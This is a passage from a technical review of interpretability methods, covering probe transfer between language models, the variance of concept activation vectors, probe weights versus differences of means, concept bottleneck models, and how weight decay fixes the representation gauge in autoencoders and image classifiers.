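The weights to use on B are therefore Mᵀw_A. Transferring a displacement, such as the difference between two class means, instead requires a map fitted from A to B. The gauge also acts on the two differently, changing a displacement d into Dd but a probe's weights w into D⁻ᵀw. Treating both as "the concept direction" leads to errors in any coordinates that stretch the space.

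Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, applied these rules to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, three models from different families. They fitted the maps on 12,800 pieces of neutral Wikipedia text, without concept labels. They then carried probes for whether an answer is true and whether a review is positive from one model to another. In all twelve combinations of concept and ordered pair of models, the carried probe's above-chance AUC was 81 to 91 per cent of that of the target model's own probe.

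That figure somewhat overstates how well the probes transferred, because the target models' own probes were close to the maximum AUC. If a model's own probe has an AUC of 0.97 and the carried probe has 0.90, the carried probe keeps 85 per cent of the AUC above 0.5, but only 68 per cent of the distance between the classes, measured in units of their spread. Sadeghi and Becker's probes kept 65 to 79 per cent of that distance.

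The result is still notable because the maps were far from exact. They explained 48 to 70 per cent of the variance in the target's representations on neutral text and only 13 to 47 per cent on the texts about the concepts. Two models can thus share a readable concept even when much of the rest of their representations does not match under a linear map.

The three model families differ in training data and architecture as well as seed, so an alignment map would probably work at least as well between two seeds of one recipe. Neither transfer study tested this, but the PolyPythias would allow a direct test.

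### How the fitting examples change a direction

Refitting a probe on different examples from the same frozen network usually changes its accuracy little, but small test sets can exaggerate the changes. For seven language models probed for syntax in *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), the standard deviation of accuracy across three probe seeds ranged from 0.000 to 0.064. All the accuracies are multiples of 1/48, which suggests a test set of 48 items. The largest standard deviation would then be about three items, and it occurred for a model whose probe was only slightly better than chance.

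A theory describes how fast this variation shrinks for concept activation vectors, the directions used in TCAV, a method Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. An analyst collects n examples of a concept, such as striped textures, and N random examples, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The classifier's weight vector is the concept activation vector, so drawing different random examples gives a different vector.

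Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the variance of this vector falls as 1/N when the concept examples stay the same. The simplest case uses the difference of means, v = x̄ − z̄, where x̄ is the mean representation of the concept examples and z̄ that of the random ones. Since x̄ is fixed, only z̄ varies. If Σ is the covariance of a single random example, the covariance of an average of N independent examples is Σ/N, so

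Cov(v) = Σ/N.

Ten times as many random examples give a tenth of the variance, and shrink the typical error by a factor of about 3.2.

Logistic regression has no such direct formula, but the same reasoning applies. The classifier gives an input z a probability σ(α + β·z) of showing the concept, where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). At the best fit with a penalty of (λ/2)‖β‖², the derivative of the objective with respect to β is zero:

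Σᵢ (1 − σ(α + β·xᵢ)) xᵢ − Σⱼ σ(α + β·zⱼ) zⱼ = λβ.

As N grows and n stays fixed, random examples come to dominate. The offset α becomes very negative, and σ(α + β·z) approaches e^α·e^(β·z). Writing A for N·e^α, which settles to a constant, the condition becomes

n·x̄ − A · (1/N) Σⱼ e^(β·zⱼ) zⱼ = λβ.

The random examples now enter only through an average of N independent terms, and a similar average determines A. The variance of such averages falls as 1/N, and small changes in them shift β roughly in proportion, so the variance of β also falls as 1/N. The theorem assumes that β approaches a limit and that very large activations are rare. Wenkmann and Garreau found roughly this decline on image, text, tabular and vision-language models, with N between 10 and 300.

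Adding random examples cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from the concept examples. If an analyst could also draw new concept examples, the total variance of the difference of means would be tr(Σₓ)/n + tr(Σ)/N, where Σₓ is the covariance of a concept example and tr adds up the variances of the coordinates. The image collection that TCAV studies often use has about 50 examples per concept. With n = 50 and equal covariances, raising N from 50 to 500 reduces the total variance by 45 per cent, and no larger N can reduce it by more than half. A direction computed with a very large N can be repeatable but still wrong if the concept examples are unrepresentative.

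TCAV uses the vector to compute a score, which is the share of inputs from a class for which a small step along the vector would raise the network's output for that class. In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, however, the variance of this score levelled off as N grew. They attribute this to inputs for which the step has almost no effect. A tiny change in the vector can reverse the sign of that effect, and the score counts each reversal in full, however small the effect. If the effect is not exactly zero, its sign must eventually settle as N grows, so in some of these experiments the variance might start falling again at a larger N.

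Their remedy is to split the random examples into s groups, compute a score from each and average the scores, which reduces the variance in proportion to 1/s. However, each group is smaller and gives a noisier vector. Noise makes signs more random and tends to move the average score towards 0.5, so even a very repeatable average can understate a concept's influence if the groups are too small.

Anyone checking a direction by resampling also needs to know what cosine pure noise would give. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes probes fitted to 32 pairs of examples in 2,048 dimensions. Its stability check redraws the 32 pairs with replacement 200 times, refits the probe each time, and counts the direction as stable if its average cosine with the original is above 0.8. Each redraw contains about 64 per cent of the original pairs, so even if the examples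 were pure noise and nearly at right angles to one another, the cosine with the original would be about 0.71 for a difference of means and about 0.80 for a lightly penalised classifier. A direction that only just passes may therefore contain almost no signal. Fitting two probes on separate halves of the data would avoid this problem, because noise would then give a cosine near 0.

### Classifier weights and differences of means

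A classifier's weights can cancel noise. For example, suppose a representation has the coordinates (s + n, n), where s is 1 for inputs with the concept and −1 for the rest, and n is noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The best classifier has weights (1, −1), because (s + n) − n = s. The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference of means points along (1, 0). Both directions are correct, but the cosine between them is only 0.71 because the weights recover s from the representation, while the difference of means describes how the representation changes with s.

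The second weight only cancels noise. If the second coordinate also had independent noise of variance u, the best weights would be proportional to (1, −1/(1 + u)), while the difference of means would still be (1, 0). A classifier therefore has to estimate how noise is correlated across coordinates, and that estimate changes with a new sample of examples.

Neuroscientists can convert such weights into an activation pattern, Cov(h)·w, which gives the covariance of each coordinate with the probe's reading. In the example, the covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying it by the weights (1, −1) gives (1, 0), the difference of means.

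Mehrafarin and Konstas made this comparison for their 150 probes of transplanted reasoning states, which covered 25 tasks, three layers and two language models. The median cosine between the difference of means and the activation pattern was 0.99 in both models. The median cosine between the probe weights and the activation pattern was 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

The figure of 0.99 is not independent evidence that the difference of means is the right direction. Sadeghi and Becker show algebraically that the classical linear discriminant's activation pattern is proportional to the difference of means. Penalised logistic regression is closely related to that discriminant. The low figures for the weights are more informative because they show how much of a real probe's direction cancels noise.

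Mehrafarin and Konstas also fitted each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine for the weights was 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in the other, compared with 0.99 for the difference of means. Any two versions share three-quarters of their training questions, so even a difference of means computed from pure noise would give about 0.75. The weights look fairly unstable by comparison.

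Experiments with images support the same distinction. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, inserted artificial concepts into images, such as a printed timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, to measure how each concept changed the activations. In all 13 convolutional layers of one image network, and on all three data sets, the difference of means was closer to this change than the linear probe's weights were. The probe's weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. The first result partly follows from the test's design, because the average change between paired images is itself a difference of means.

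### Choosing an estimator

For detecting a concept, a classifier that takes the noise into account is usually better. Sadeghi and Becker compared a whole range of directions,

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference of means, Σ_W is the covariance within the classes and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that cancels noise, and a very large one gives the difference of means. In the example above, w_λ is proportional to (1, −1/(1 + λ)). Detection worked best with λ near the average within-class variance per dimension, where the AUC was 0.96 to 0.98. For the difference of means, it was only 0.60 to 0.89.

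The difference of means is usually the better choice for steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at strengths that equally disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text. The best probe for truthfulness changed the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two did better than both. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used matching texts for probing and steering.

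Steering directions also transferred less well between models. The difference of means kept 44 to 93 per cent of its effect. In 11 of the 12 cases, this was a smaller share than the corresponding probe kept of its performance. A stable direction is not necessarily useful, either. When Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged their steering directions over a whole task, accuracy stayed about the same as without steering. Directions built separately for each question raised accuracy from 46 to 85 per cent in Llama and from 52 to 86 per cent in Qwen, but building them required the correct answers.

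The difference of means also gives a steadier direction than a classifier across repeated fits on one network. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using it with as many random examples as resources allow, partly because it is much faster to compute.

Readings from the difference of means are less dependable across networks, however. Suppose a second run represents the example above as (s + n, s + 2n), which is a gauge of the first. An unpenalised classifier refitted on this run has weights (2, −1) and again returns s. The difference of means now points along (1, 1) and gives 2s + 3n, compared with s + n in the first run. The noise is 50% larger relative to the signal, and if n is normally distributed, the AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.83. A classifier refitted on each run, with a light penalty and enough examples to estimate the noise, is therefore better than a difference of means for comparing how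 two runs score the same inputs.

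## Information that a classifier carries but does not use

Refitting a probe on each run can make the readings agree only if both runs represent the property. Ordinary training does not guarantee this for a property the task does not require. For example, one network trained to recognise birds may encode the background of a photograph in its last hidden layer, while another discards it. If the first network's head ignores the background, the two networks can still label every photograph identically.

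### Which properties the outputs determine

*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) gives an exact condition for inferring a property of a representation from a network's outputs. The paper considers a class of allowed pairs (h, c), where h is a representation and c is a head. Each pair produces a predictor f(x) = c(h(x)), and all the pairs that produce the same predictor form a fibre. The predictor determines a property of h exactly when the property has the same value for every pair in the fibre.

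The proof has two cases. If all the pairs in a fibre share one value, the predictor f determines that value. If two of them have different values, even someone who knows f on every possible input cannot tell which value is right.

Whether the outputs of a classifier f determine a property of its representation h depends on which pairs of representation and head are allowed. Suppose the property is that h gives the same vector for a photograph and its mirror image. If every allowed head turns different vectors into different outputs, h ignores mirroring exactly when f does, so we can test for the property by looking only at the outputs. But most classifiers have heads that turn some different vectors into the same output. For example, a linear head that turns 512 numbers into ten class scores uses a 10 × 512 matrix, so the representation can move in at least 502 independent directions without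 changing any score.

### Appending what the head ignores

To show that a property can vary within a fibre, take a trained pair (h, c) and any quantity q(x) computed from the input, such as a code for how far an image has turned. Define a longer representation and a head that drops the new part:

h′(x) = (h(x), q(x)), c′(u, v) = c(u).

Then for every input x,

c′(h′(x)) = c′(h(x), q(x)) = c(h(x)).

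The two networks give the same output everywhere, so they have the same loss and accuracy. But a linear probe can recover q(x) perfectly from h′. If q changes when the image is rotated, h′ changes too, even if h does not. h′ is also less compressed than h, since it has more coordinates. So if the class allows both pairs, the outputs do not determine what a probe will recover, whether the representation is invariant, or how compressed it is.

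*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) starts from the opposite intuition, that if two language models give identical outputs on all inputs, an ideal probe trained on one should have a counterpart on the other. This is reasonable for properties of the models' behaviour, but a probe for q has no counterpart on h if h carries no information about q.

Sevetlidis measured the effect on classifiers for CIFAR-10 and STL-10, two collections of photographs with ten classes each. The appended part was 128 learned coordinates that encode whether an image has been flipped, recoloured, cropped or rotated. Appending them changed no predictions, but it raised a probe's accuracy at identifying the transformation from 59.5 to 79.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 57.3 to 70.3 per cent on STL-10.

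To measure invariance, Sevetlidis divided the distance between h(x) and the representation of the transformed image by the length of h(x), and averaged over images. This figure rose by 0.05 to 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and by 0.11 to 0.23 on STL-10, depending on the transformation. Measured in standard deviations across images, the increases ranged from about 0.5 to 2.3.

The controls revealed weaknesses in two of the readings, effective rank and rotation invariance. Appending 128 random coordinates left the probe's accuracy almost unchanged, but it raised the effective rank, an estimate of how many directions the representations spread across, from 15.9 to 38.7 on CIFAR-10. The informative coordinates raised it only to 20.1. Appending a colour histogram made the CIFAR-10 representation look slightly more invariant to rotation, because the histogram hardly changes when an image is rotated but adds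 to the length in the measure's denominator.

All these effect sizes depend on what Sevetlidis chose to append and on its scale. They show that the readings can change while the outputs stay fixed, but not how much the readings change in training.

### The Waterbirds comparison

Sevetlidis also compared networks that had learned their representations in training. The networks classified photographs of birds as waterbirds or landbirds, with either water or land in the background. Each network started from a pretrained ResNet-18 and had a linear head, and Sevetlidis used ten seeds for each training method.

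The main comparison covered plain training and four constraints. A deterministic bottleneck compresses the representation. A variational information bottleneck adds noise to the representation and penalises the information it carries about the input. An invariance penalty discourages changes when the image is distorted. A supervised contrastive loss pulls together the representations of images with the same label.

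Each constraint had several settings, and for each seed Sevetlidis picked the one whose validation accuracy and cross-entropy came closest to those of the plain run with that seed. The tolerances were one percentage point for accuracy and 0.05 for cross-entropy. The table gives means and standard deviations over the ten seeds. Guessing would give the background probe an accuracy of 50 per cent.

| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Background probe (%) | Invariance distance | Effective rank |
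|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 87.7 ± 1.4 | 88.7 ± 0.5 | 0.39 ± 0.10 | 35.7 ± 18.9 |
| Deterministic bottleneck | 88.3 ± 1.2 | 82.1 ± 2.7 | 0.28 ± 0.10 | 1.9 ± 0.4 |
| Variational bottleneck | 88.8 ± 1.0 | 85.5 ± 1.2 | 0.44 ± 0.13 | 1.8 ± 1.2 |
| Invariance penalty | 89.0 ± 1.3 | 89.3 ± 0.5 | 0.33 ± 0.10 | 20.8 ± 14.8 |
| Supervised contrastive | 88.8 ± 1.8 | 89.3 ± 0.6 | 0.36 ± 0.09 | 18.7 ± 6.9 |

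The two bottlenecks reduced the effective rank to about 2, but a probe could still easily read the background. The invariance penalty made the representation somewhat steadier under distortion but removed none of the background information. A fifth constraint, an adversarial loss meant to remove the background, lowered the probe's accuracy by only 0.4 points but cut the effective rank by 32.

Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was only 55 to 63 per cent, so the predictions probably depend partly on the background. The matched networks also have similar average performance but are different predictors, so they do not belong to one fibre.

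With plain training, the standard deviation across seeds was only 0.5 points for the background probe's accuracy, but more than half the mean for the effective rank. The deterministic bottleneck made the rank more stable but the probe's accuracy less repeatable. The variational bottleneck did not stabilise the rank relative to its mean, since the standard deviation of 1.2 was two-thirds of the mean of 1.8. Some of this spread may come from the matching, which could give each seed a different penalty strength.

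### How far a new seed moves

Sevetlidis's theorem describes which solutions exist, but training might reach only a few of them. If training nearly always produces similar representations, a reading can be repeatable even though the outputs do not determine it. The background probe's steady readings under plain training seem to be an example, although starting every run from the same pretrained weights probably helped.

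Sevetlidis also compared trained networks with nearly identical predictions. In the examples given, pairs of networks disagreed on about 2 per cent of coloured digits or 5 per cent of faces, and their probe scores differed by less than 0.03. The comparison held the seed fixed, so it does not measure the effect of changing the seed.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) provides more direct evidence from networks trained on generated images in which some factors are irrelevant to the task. It estimates how much of the uncertainty about such a factor the representation removes, beyond what a set of labelled concepts already reveals. For networks trained to name an object's shape, the figure for the irrelevant orientation was 42.7 per cent, with a spread of 9.1 points. On a second data set, the figure for an irrelevant position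 was 11.3 per cent, with a spread of 0.1. Ordinary networks therefore carry information that their task does not require, and how much the amount varies seems to depend heavily on the task.

### Training the concept readings directly

One can train a network to make a concept readable by adding a loss that penalises errors in the reading. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) did this in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, using networks that first predict a list of human-chosen concepts and then predict the label from those predictions alone. For knee X-rays, the concepts include bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the label is the severity of arthritis.

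If g maps an image to its concept scores and f maps the scores to a label, joint training minimises

Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ],

where yᵢ is the true label of image i, cᵢⱼ is its annotation for concept j, and L_Y and L_C measure the errors in the label and the concepts. A larger λ gives the concepts more weight. Koh and colleagues also tried training g on the concepts alone and fitting f afterwards.

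The supervised readings were more accurate than probes on standard networks, and their average error varied less between seeds. On the X-rays, the error (± two standard deviations over seeds) was 0.543 ± 0.014 for jointly trained concepts and 0.680 ± 0.038 for probes. Training g separately reduced the variation to ± 0.004.

For yes-or-no concepts, two runs can disagree on at most twice the error rate, so a lower error rate also lowers the maximum disagreement. On bird photographs, the joint model got 3.1 per cent of concept labels wrong and the probes got 9.3 per cent wrong. Two runs of the joint model could therefore disagree on at most 6.2 per cent of the labels, and two runs of the probes on at most 18.6 per cent.

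The set of concepts that the label depends on is much less repeatable. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained ten such models with different seeds on a pretrained image network and listed the ten most influential concepts in each. On a collection of animal photographs with 85 concepts, the lists from the models of near-best accuracy together contained 43 different concepts. Full agreement would give 10, and ten random lists would give about 61. The lists probably differ because many concepts occur together, so the head can put its weight on any of several.

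The concept scores themselves were more alike, with an average cosine between runs of 0.80 for two similar bird species and 0.85 for bobcats and leopards. The runs could produce these cosines even if they agreed on which concepts are present and differed only in the sizes of the scores.

Feng and colleagues then trained models with an added term that rewards different concept scores. For bobcats and leopards, the cosine fell to 0.16, and accuracy on both animals was slightly higher than before. These models used small trainable modules on a frozen network, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that changing the seed reaches only a small part of the available solutions.

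The concept list can also vary. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) used a language model to generate its list a second time. Accuracy on ImageNet was 71.95 per cent with the original list and 71.89 with the new one, but the concepts behind individual decisions could differ considerably.

### Keeping other information out of a concept score

A concept score can correctly indicate whether a concept is present and also carry other information. Scores of 4 and 9 both correspond to a probability above 98 per cent that the concept is present, so the concept loss hardly distinguishes them, but the head can use the difference. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" because the name helps to predict "male". *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based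 Models* (2026) defines such task leakage as occurring when a score contains more information about the label than the true concept does.

Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty against this. For a yes-or-no concept, they set a target tⱼ of 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The loss gains the term

γ Σⱼ (zⱼ − tⱼ)²,

where zⱼ is the score. All images with the concept should then get nearly the same score. Training also adds noise to the scores, so small remaining differences carry little information.

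On the generated shapes, an ordinary concept bottleneck still removed 20.6 per cent of the uncertainty about orientation, with a spread of 3.3 points across runs. Even the weakest penalty reduced both numbers to 0.0, and shape recognition stayed at 100 per cent. This is the clearest case of a training term that makes runs agree on readings of irrelevant information.

Removing information that the head uses lowers accuracy. The wall and floor colours helped to determine the shape in this data set but were not among the concepts. At its strongest setting, the penalty removed them too, and accuracy fell to 30.1 per cent. On ordinary photographs from CIFAR-10, the strongest penalty reduced the leftover information only from 18.5 to 17.6 per cent.

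### Concept whitening

*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) builds the constraint into a layer. The module replaces batch normalisation, a standard rescaling step, with one that whitens the layer's activations and rotates them so that chosen axes line up with known concepts. Examples of those concepts help determine the rotation, which whitening alone does not.

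In principle, this should make the concept axes comparable between runs, but whitened axes are uncorrelated, so two concepts that usually occur together cannot both match their axes exactly. Whitening also keeps information that the classifier does not use. There seem to be no published measurements of how well the axes agree across seeds. Reports of "concept stability" may not help, since *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the term for how well one model's concepts survive corruption of the image.

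### Agreement that comes from the training labels

Supervised readings may agree across runs only because every run used the same annotations. The appended-information construction adds the scores of a separately trained concept predictor to any classifier's representation, and the classifier's head ignores them. The readings are then as repeatable as that predictor, but the classifier's decisions do not depend on them. Koh and colleagues describe a realistic version, in which a network predicts the concepts and the label separately from the same representation, so editing the concept predictions does not change the label.

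A concept bottleneck avoids this problem because the label depends on the concept scores, but those scores may not measure the concepts. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, using the standard collection of bird photographs. Researchers usually give every photograph of a species the same concept labels, even for parts the photograph does not show. Only about 82 per cent of these labels match the annotations of individual photographs. The 97 per cent concept accuracy that Koh and colleagues reported on these birds therefore cannot come only from detecting each feature in the photograph. A model can reach it by recognising the species and predicting its typical features, and two runs that do this will agree even about hidden legs.

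Species accuracy also suggests that concept scores carry information beyond the concepts themselves. Classifiers given the true annotations for each photograph identified the right species only 37.5 per cent of the time, while common concept models exceed 70 per cent. The annotations are noisy, so 37.5 per cent is not a strict ceiling. But when Saralajew and colleagues restricted a network to small patches of the image, the species accuracy recoverable from its concept scores fell from 72 to 43 per cent, so much of the extra information had come from elsewhere in the picture. Even the restricted network often used the bird's head to predict concepts about its wings and tail.

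Concept embedding models, a popular variant that gives each concept a vector as well as a score, did worse. The scores shown to the user were not enough to reconstruct the models' predictions, and covering the relevant part of the bird barely changed those scores.

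## Distances between inputs, and the effect of weight decay

Many analyses of representations use the distance between h(x₁) and h(x₂), without a probe, to measure how different two inputs are, for example to find similar images in a collection or to compare a network with brain recordings. Mehrer and colleagues showed in 2020 that image networks differing only in their initial weights can have measurably different representations. Distances taken from a single network may therefore depend partly on its seed.

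A gauge could cause this, because stretching a representation changes distances but not outputs. But Cain inserted such stretches by hand, which doesn't show that training produces them. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) works out how training selects the stretch in a network simple enough to solve exactly. In that network, the random starting weights determine the stretch, and weight decay removes their influence.

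### Comparing the distances from two runs

For a set of test inputs, the distance matrix D lists the squared distance between every pair:

Dᵢⱼ = ‖h(xᵢ) − h(xⱼ)‖².

Rotating a representation leaves D unchanged, and dividing D by its average entry removes the overall scale. Researchers can therefore compare the rescaled matrices of two runs without an alignment map. One measure Shi and colleagues use is the root mean square difference between the two matrices, referred to below as the distance gap.

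A more common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019. Subtract the average representation from every h(xᵢ), and let Kᵢⱼ be the dot product of the resulting vectors for inputs i and j. For runs A and B,

CKA = Σ KᴬᵢⱼKᴮᵢⱼ / √(Σ (Kᴬᵢⱼ)² · Σ (Kᴮᵢⱼ)²),

where the sums run over all pairs of inputs. This is the cosine between the two matrices, treated as long lists of numbers. It equals 1 exactly when the distances in one run are a constant multiple of those in the other.

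Two representations can have a high CKA and still differ in important ways. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt deleted principal components, the directions along which representations vary, from the last layer of a BERT model, starting with the weakest. They had to delete 97 per cent of them before the change measured by CKA exceeded the change from a new pretraining seed. By then the accuracy of a sentiment probe had fallen from 80 to 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

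CKA weights each direction by the square of its variance. Suppose a representation has one direction with variance 10 and ten directions with variance 1. Deleting the ten weak directions removes half of the total variance, but the CKA between the full and reduced representations is still 0.95.

Other measures have the opposite fault. A score based on canonical correlations, which gives weak directions more weight, detected the deletions at about 55 per cent. But by that score, layer 7 of one BERT model was further from layer 7 of a model trained with another seed than from any other layer of its own network. Whether models trained with different seeds appear similar therefore depends partly on the measure, and a single CKA value is weak evidence either way.

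### How the starting weights fix the distances

The network that Shi and colleagues solved is a linear autoencoder. An encoder matrix E compresses an input x into a shorter vector Ex, and a decoder matrix W reconstructs the input as WEx. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error. The encoder corresponds to h and the decoder to the head.

If Ex has n coordinates, the best reconstruction keeps the n directions in which the data vary most and discards the rest. Let the columns of U be those directions. Every optimal solution then has the form

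E = VUᵀ, W = UV⁻¹

for some invertible matrix V. The data determine the product WE = UUᵀ, from which V has cancelled. V is the gauge.

What selects V is a quantity that training cannot change. Consider gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Let Σ be the matrix of average products of the input coordinates, and let Γ = (I − WE)Σ. The encoder changes at the rate 2WᵀΓ and the decoder at the rate 2ΓEᵀ. The product rule gives

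d(EEᵀ)/dt = 2(WᵀΓEᵀ + EΓᵀW) = d(WᵀW)/dt.

EEᵀ and WᵀW always change by the same amount, so their difference C = EEᵀ − WᵀW keeps its initial value C₀. C₀ measures the imbalance between the encoder and the decoder, and it is random because the initial weights are random.

At an optimal solution, EEᵀ = VVᵀ and WᵀW = (VVᵀ)⁻¹. The conserved imbalance therefore requires

VVᵀ − (VVᵀ)⁻¹ = C₀.

Each eigenvalue λ of C₀ then fixes one eigenvalue s of VVᵀ through s − 1/s = λ. Multiplying by s gives s² − λs − 1 = 0, and the positive solution is

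s = (λ + √(λ² + 4))/2.

The number s is the factor by which the encoder multiplies squared lengths in one direction. For λ = 1.5, the square root is 2.5 and s = 2. For λ = −1.5, s = 0.5. An encoder whose initial imbalance has these two eigenvalues ends up doubling squared lengths in one direction of the data and halving them in a perpendicular direction.

A second run could have the same two eigenvalues with their directions swapped. Two inputs one unit apart in the first direction would then have a squared distance of 2 in one run and 0.5 in the other, and the reverse would hold in the second direction, so which pair is closer would depend on the run. If the inputs vary equally in both directions, the CKA between the runs is (2·0.5 + 0.5·2)/(2² + 0.5²), or about 0.47, even though both autoencoders reconstruct every input identically.

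More training data does not remove the difference between runs, because a larger sample only determines U more precisely. The random initialisation sets C₀ before training, and gradient flow preserves it. Shi and colleagues prove that two runs with independent random initialisations almost surely have a CKA below 1 at every sample size. The theorem does not quantify the gap, which depends on the scale of the initial weights.

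### Removing the imbalance

Weight decay adds μ(‖E‖² + ‖W‖²) to the loss, where ‖E‖² is the sum of the squared entries of E and μ sets the strength. In a direction with stretch s, the encoder contributes s to this sum and the decoder contributes 1/s. These add up to 2.5 when s is 2 or 0.5, and to a minimum of 2 when s is 1. The reconstruction error is the same in all these cases, so among them the loss is lowest at s = 1, even when μ is small.

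With the penalty included, the earlier calculation gives dC/dt = −4μC, so the initial imbalance decays exponentially instead of persisting. If μ is small and training is short, some of the imbalance may remain at the end.

Weight decay does not bring every stretch to exactly 1, because it also shrinks the reconstruction slightly. At the optimum, the squared-length factor in a direction where the data have variance v is 1 − μ/v. With μ = 0.075, the factor is 0.98 for a variance of 4 and 0.95 for a variance of 1.5. With μ = 0.75, the factors are 0.81 and 0.5. Two laboratories that use different decay strengths could each get repeatable distances and still disagree, so agreement depends on a shared choice of strength as well as on the data.

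Tying the weights (requiring W = Eᵀ) makes EEᵀ equal to WᵀW throughout training. Every stretch is then 1 at the optimum, and two runs on the same data can differ only by a rotation or reflection. Very small initial weights have almost the same effect under gradient flow because C₀ is near zero, but this is less reliable because it depends on an optimiser that conserves C. Weight decay leads to the same solution under any optimiser that reaches the minimum of the penalised loss.

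The balanced solution is also the most robust to noise in the weights. Braun and colleagues found that this kind of robustness ties the representation of a two-layer linear network to its task, whereas low error on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not. In the autoencoder, if the encoder and decoder have small independent errors with variance τ² in a direction with stretch s, the variance of the resulting output error is proportional to τ²(s + 1/s). This is smallest at s = 1, the solution that weight decay favours when μ is small. Robustness to such errors makes the network more reliable, but does not make its distances a better measure of how similar two inputs are.

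### Tests on the autoencoder

Shi and colleagues preregistered their predictions and decision rules. The inputs had 16 coordinates but varied mainly in four directions, and the encoder represented each input with four numbers. The two runs in each pair had different initial weights and, except in the unlimited-data condition, different training samples. The team compared the two runs' representations of 256 test inputs.

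With plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs trained on 256, 4,096 or 65,536 examples agreed on distances, CKA or nearest neighbours. None of 500 pairs agreed when the team trained on the exact statistics of the data, which is equivalent to having unlimited examples. The disagreements were substantial. With 65,536 examples, a typical pair had a CKA of about 0.85 and shared about 72 per cent of each input's ten nearest neighbours.

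Weight decay, tied weights and small initial weights each made agreement reliable from 4,096 examples, with at least 47 of 48 pairs within tolerance. These remedies remove the gauge but not sampling error, so with only 256 examples the two samples still gave noticeably different main directions, and none of the remedies produced agreement on distances or neighbours.

The table shows how many of the 500 pairs agreed with unlimited data. It includes two common optimisers that, unlike gradient flow, do not conserve the imbalance.

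| Training | Neighbours | Distances | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 164 | 12 | 322 |
| Adam | 13 | 0 | 172 |
| Weight decay, tied weights or small initial weights | at least 488 | at least 488 | at least 488 |

The sizes of the stretches also matched the theory. With steps small enough to approximate gradient flow, the largest squared-length factor in a run was typically 4.66 times the smallest, and the theory predicted 4.67. Under weight decay the ratio was 1.0330, and the prediction was 1.0329. Stochastic gradient descent and Adam gave ratios between these, 1.19 and 1.54, so they reduce the imbalance without removing it.

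One preregistered prediction failed. It was that the average disagreement under plain gradient descent would be as large with 65,536 examples as with unlimited data, but on distances and CKA the result fell just outside the permitted range. This is very little evidence against the theory, because by the plan's own estimate the test would pass only about 46 per cent of the time even if the two averages were equal, and runs with the same starting weights showed almost no difference between the two amounts of data.

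### Tests on image classifiers

The same team then trained classifiers on CIFAR-5m, a dataset of millions of small images. Each network computes 256 features from an image. A matrix M turns them into nine coordinates u, and a second matrix W turns u into nine outputs y, which determine the class scores. As in the autoencoder, a change to W can cancel an invertible change to M, so the task determines u only up to a gauge.

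The team trained the networks by stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. The treatments differed only in how they handled M and W: no weight decay, weight decay, or initial values ten times smaller. The team ran 96 pairs for each combination of treatment and amount of data, and the two runs in a pair also had different training images. A pair counted as agreeing on u if its disagreement was no larger than the largest disagreement the team had seen between the outputs y of pilot runs.

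With 250,000 training images and weight decay, all 96 pairs agreed on distances, neighbours and every other measure. Without weight decay, 65 of the 96 agreed on distances. With 25,000 images, no pair agreed under any treatment, because the tolerance came from pilot runs with 100,000 images. A second experiment used a separate tolerance for each treatment and amount of data. With weight decay, all 96 pairs then agreed on distances and neighbours, for both 25,000 and 250,000 images. Without weight decay, no pair agreed on distances with 25,000 images, and only 5 did with 250,000. The latter count was 65 in the first experiment, which shows how much these counts depend on the tolerance.

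Weight decay removed only a small part of the total disagreement. Without it, the distance gap in u averaged 0.205 at 250,000 images, and it typically exceeded the gap in the outputs by 0.020. About nine-tenths of the disagreement was therefore already present in the outputs, and no choice of gauge can remove that part, because the networks had learned different functions.

Several predictions about these networks failed:

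- The team expected small initial weights to work about as well as weight decay, but only 82 of 96 pairs agreed on distances. Momentum had rebuilt the imbalance during training, from 0.0098 to 6.92.
- Replacing momentum with a close approximation of gradient flow for M and W did not rescue the prediction. Starting from small weights, 8 of 96 pairs agreed with 25,000 images and 93 with 250,000. Starting from an exactly balanced head, 20 and 35 agreed.
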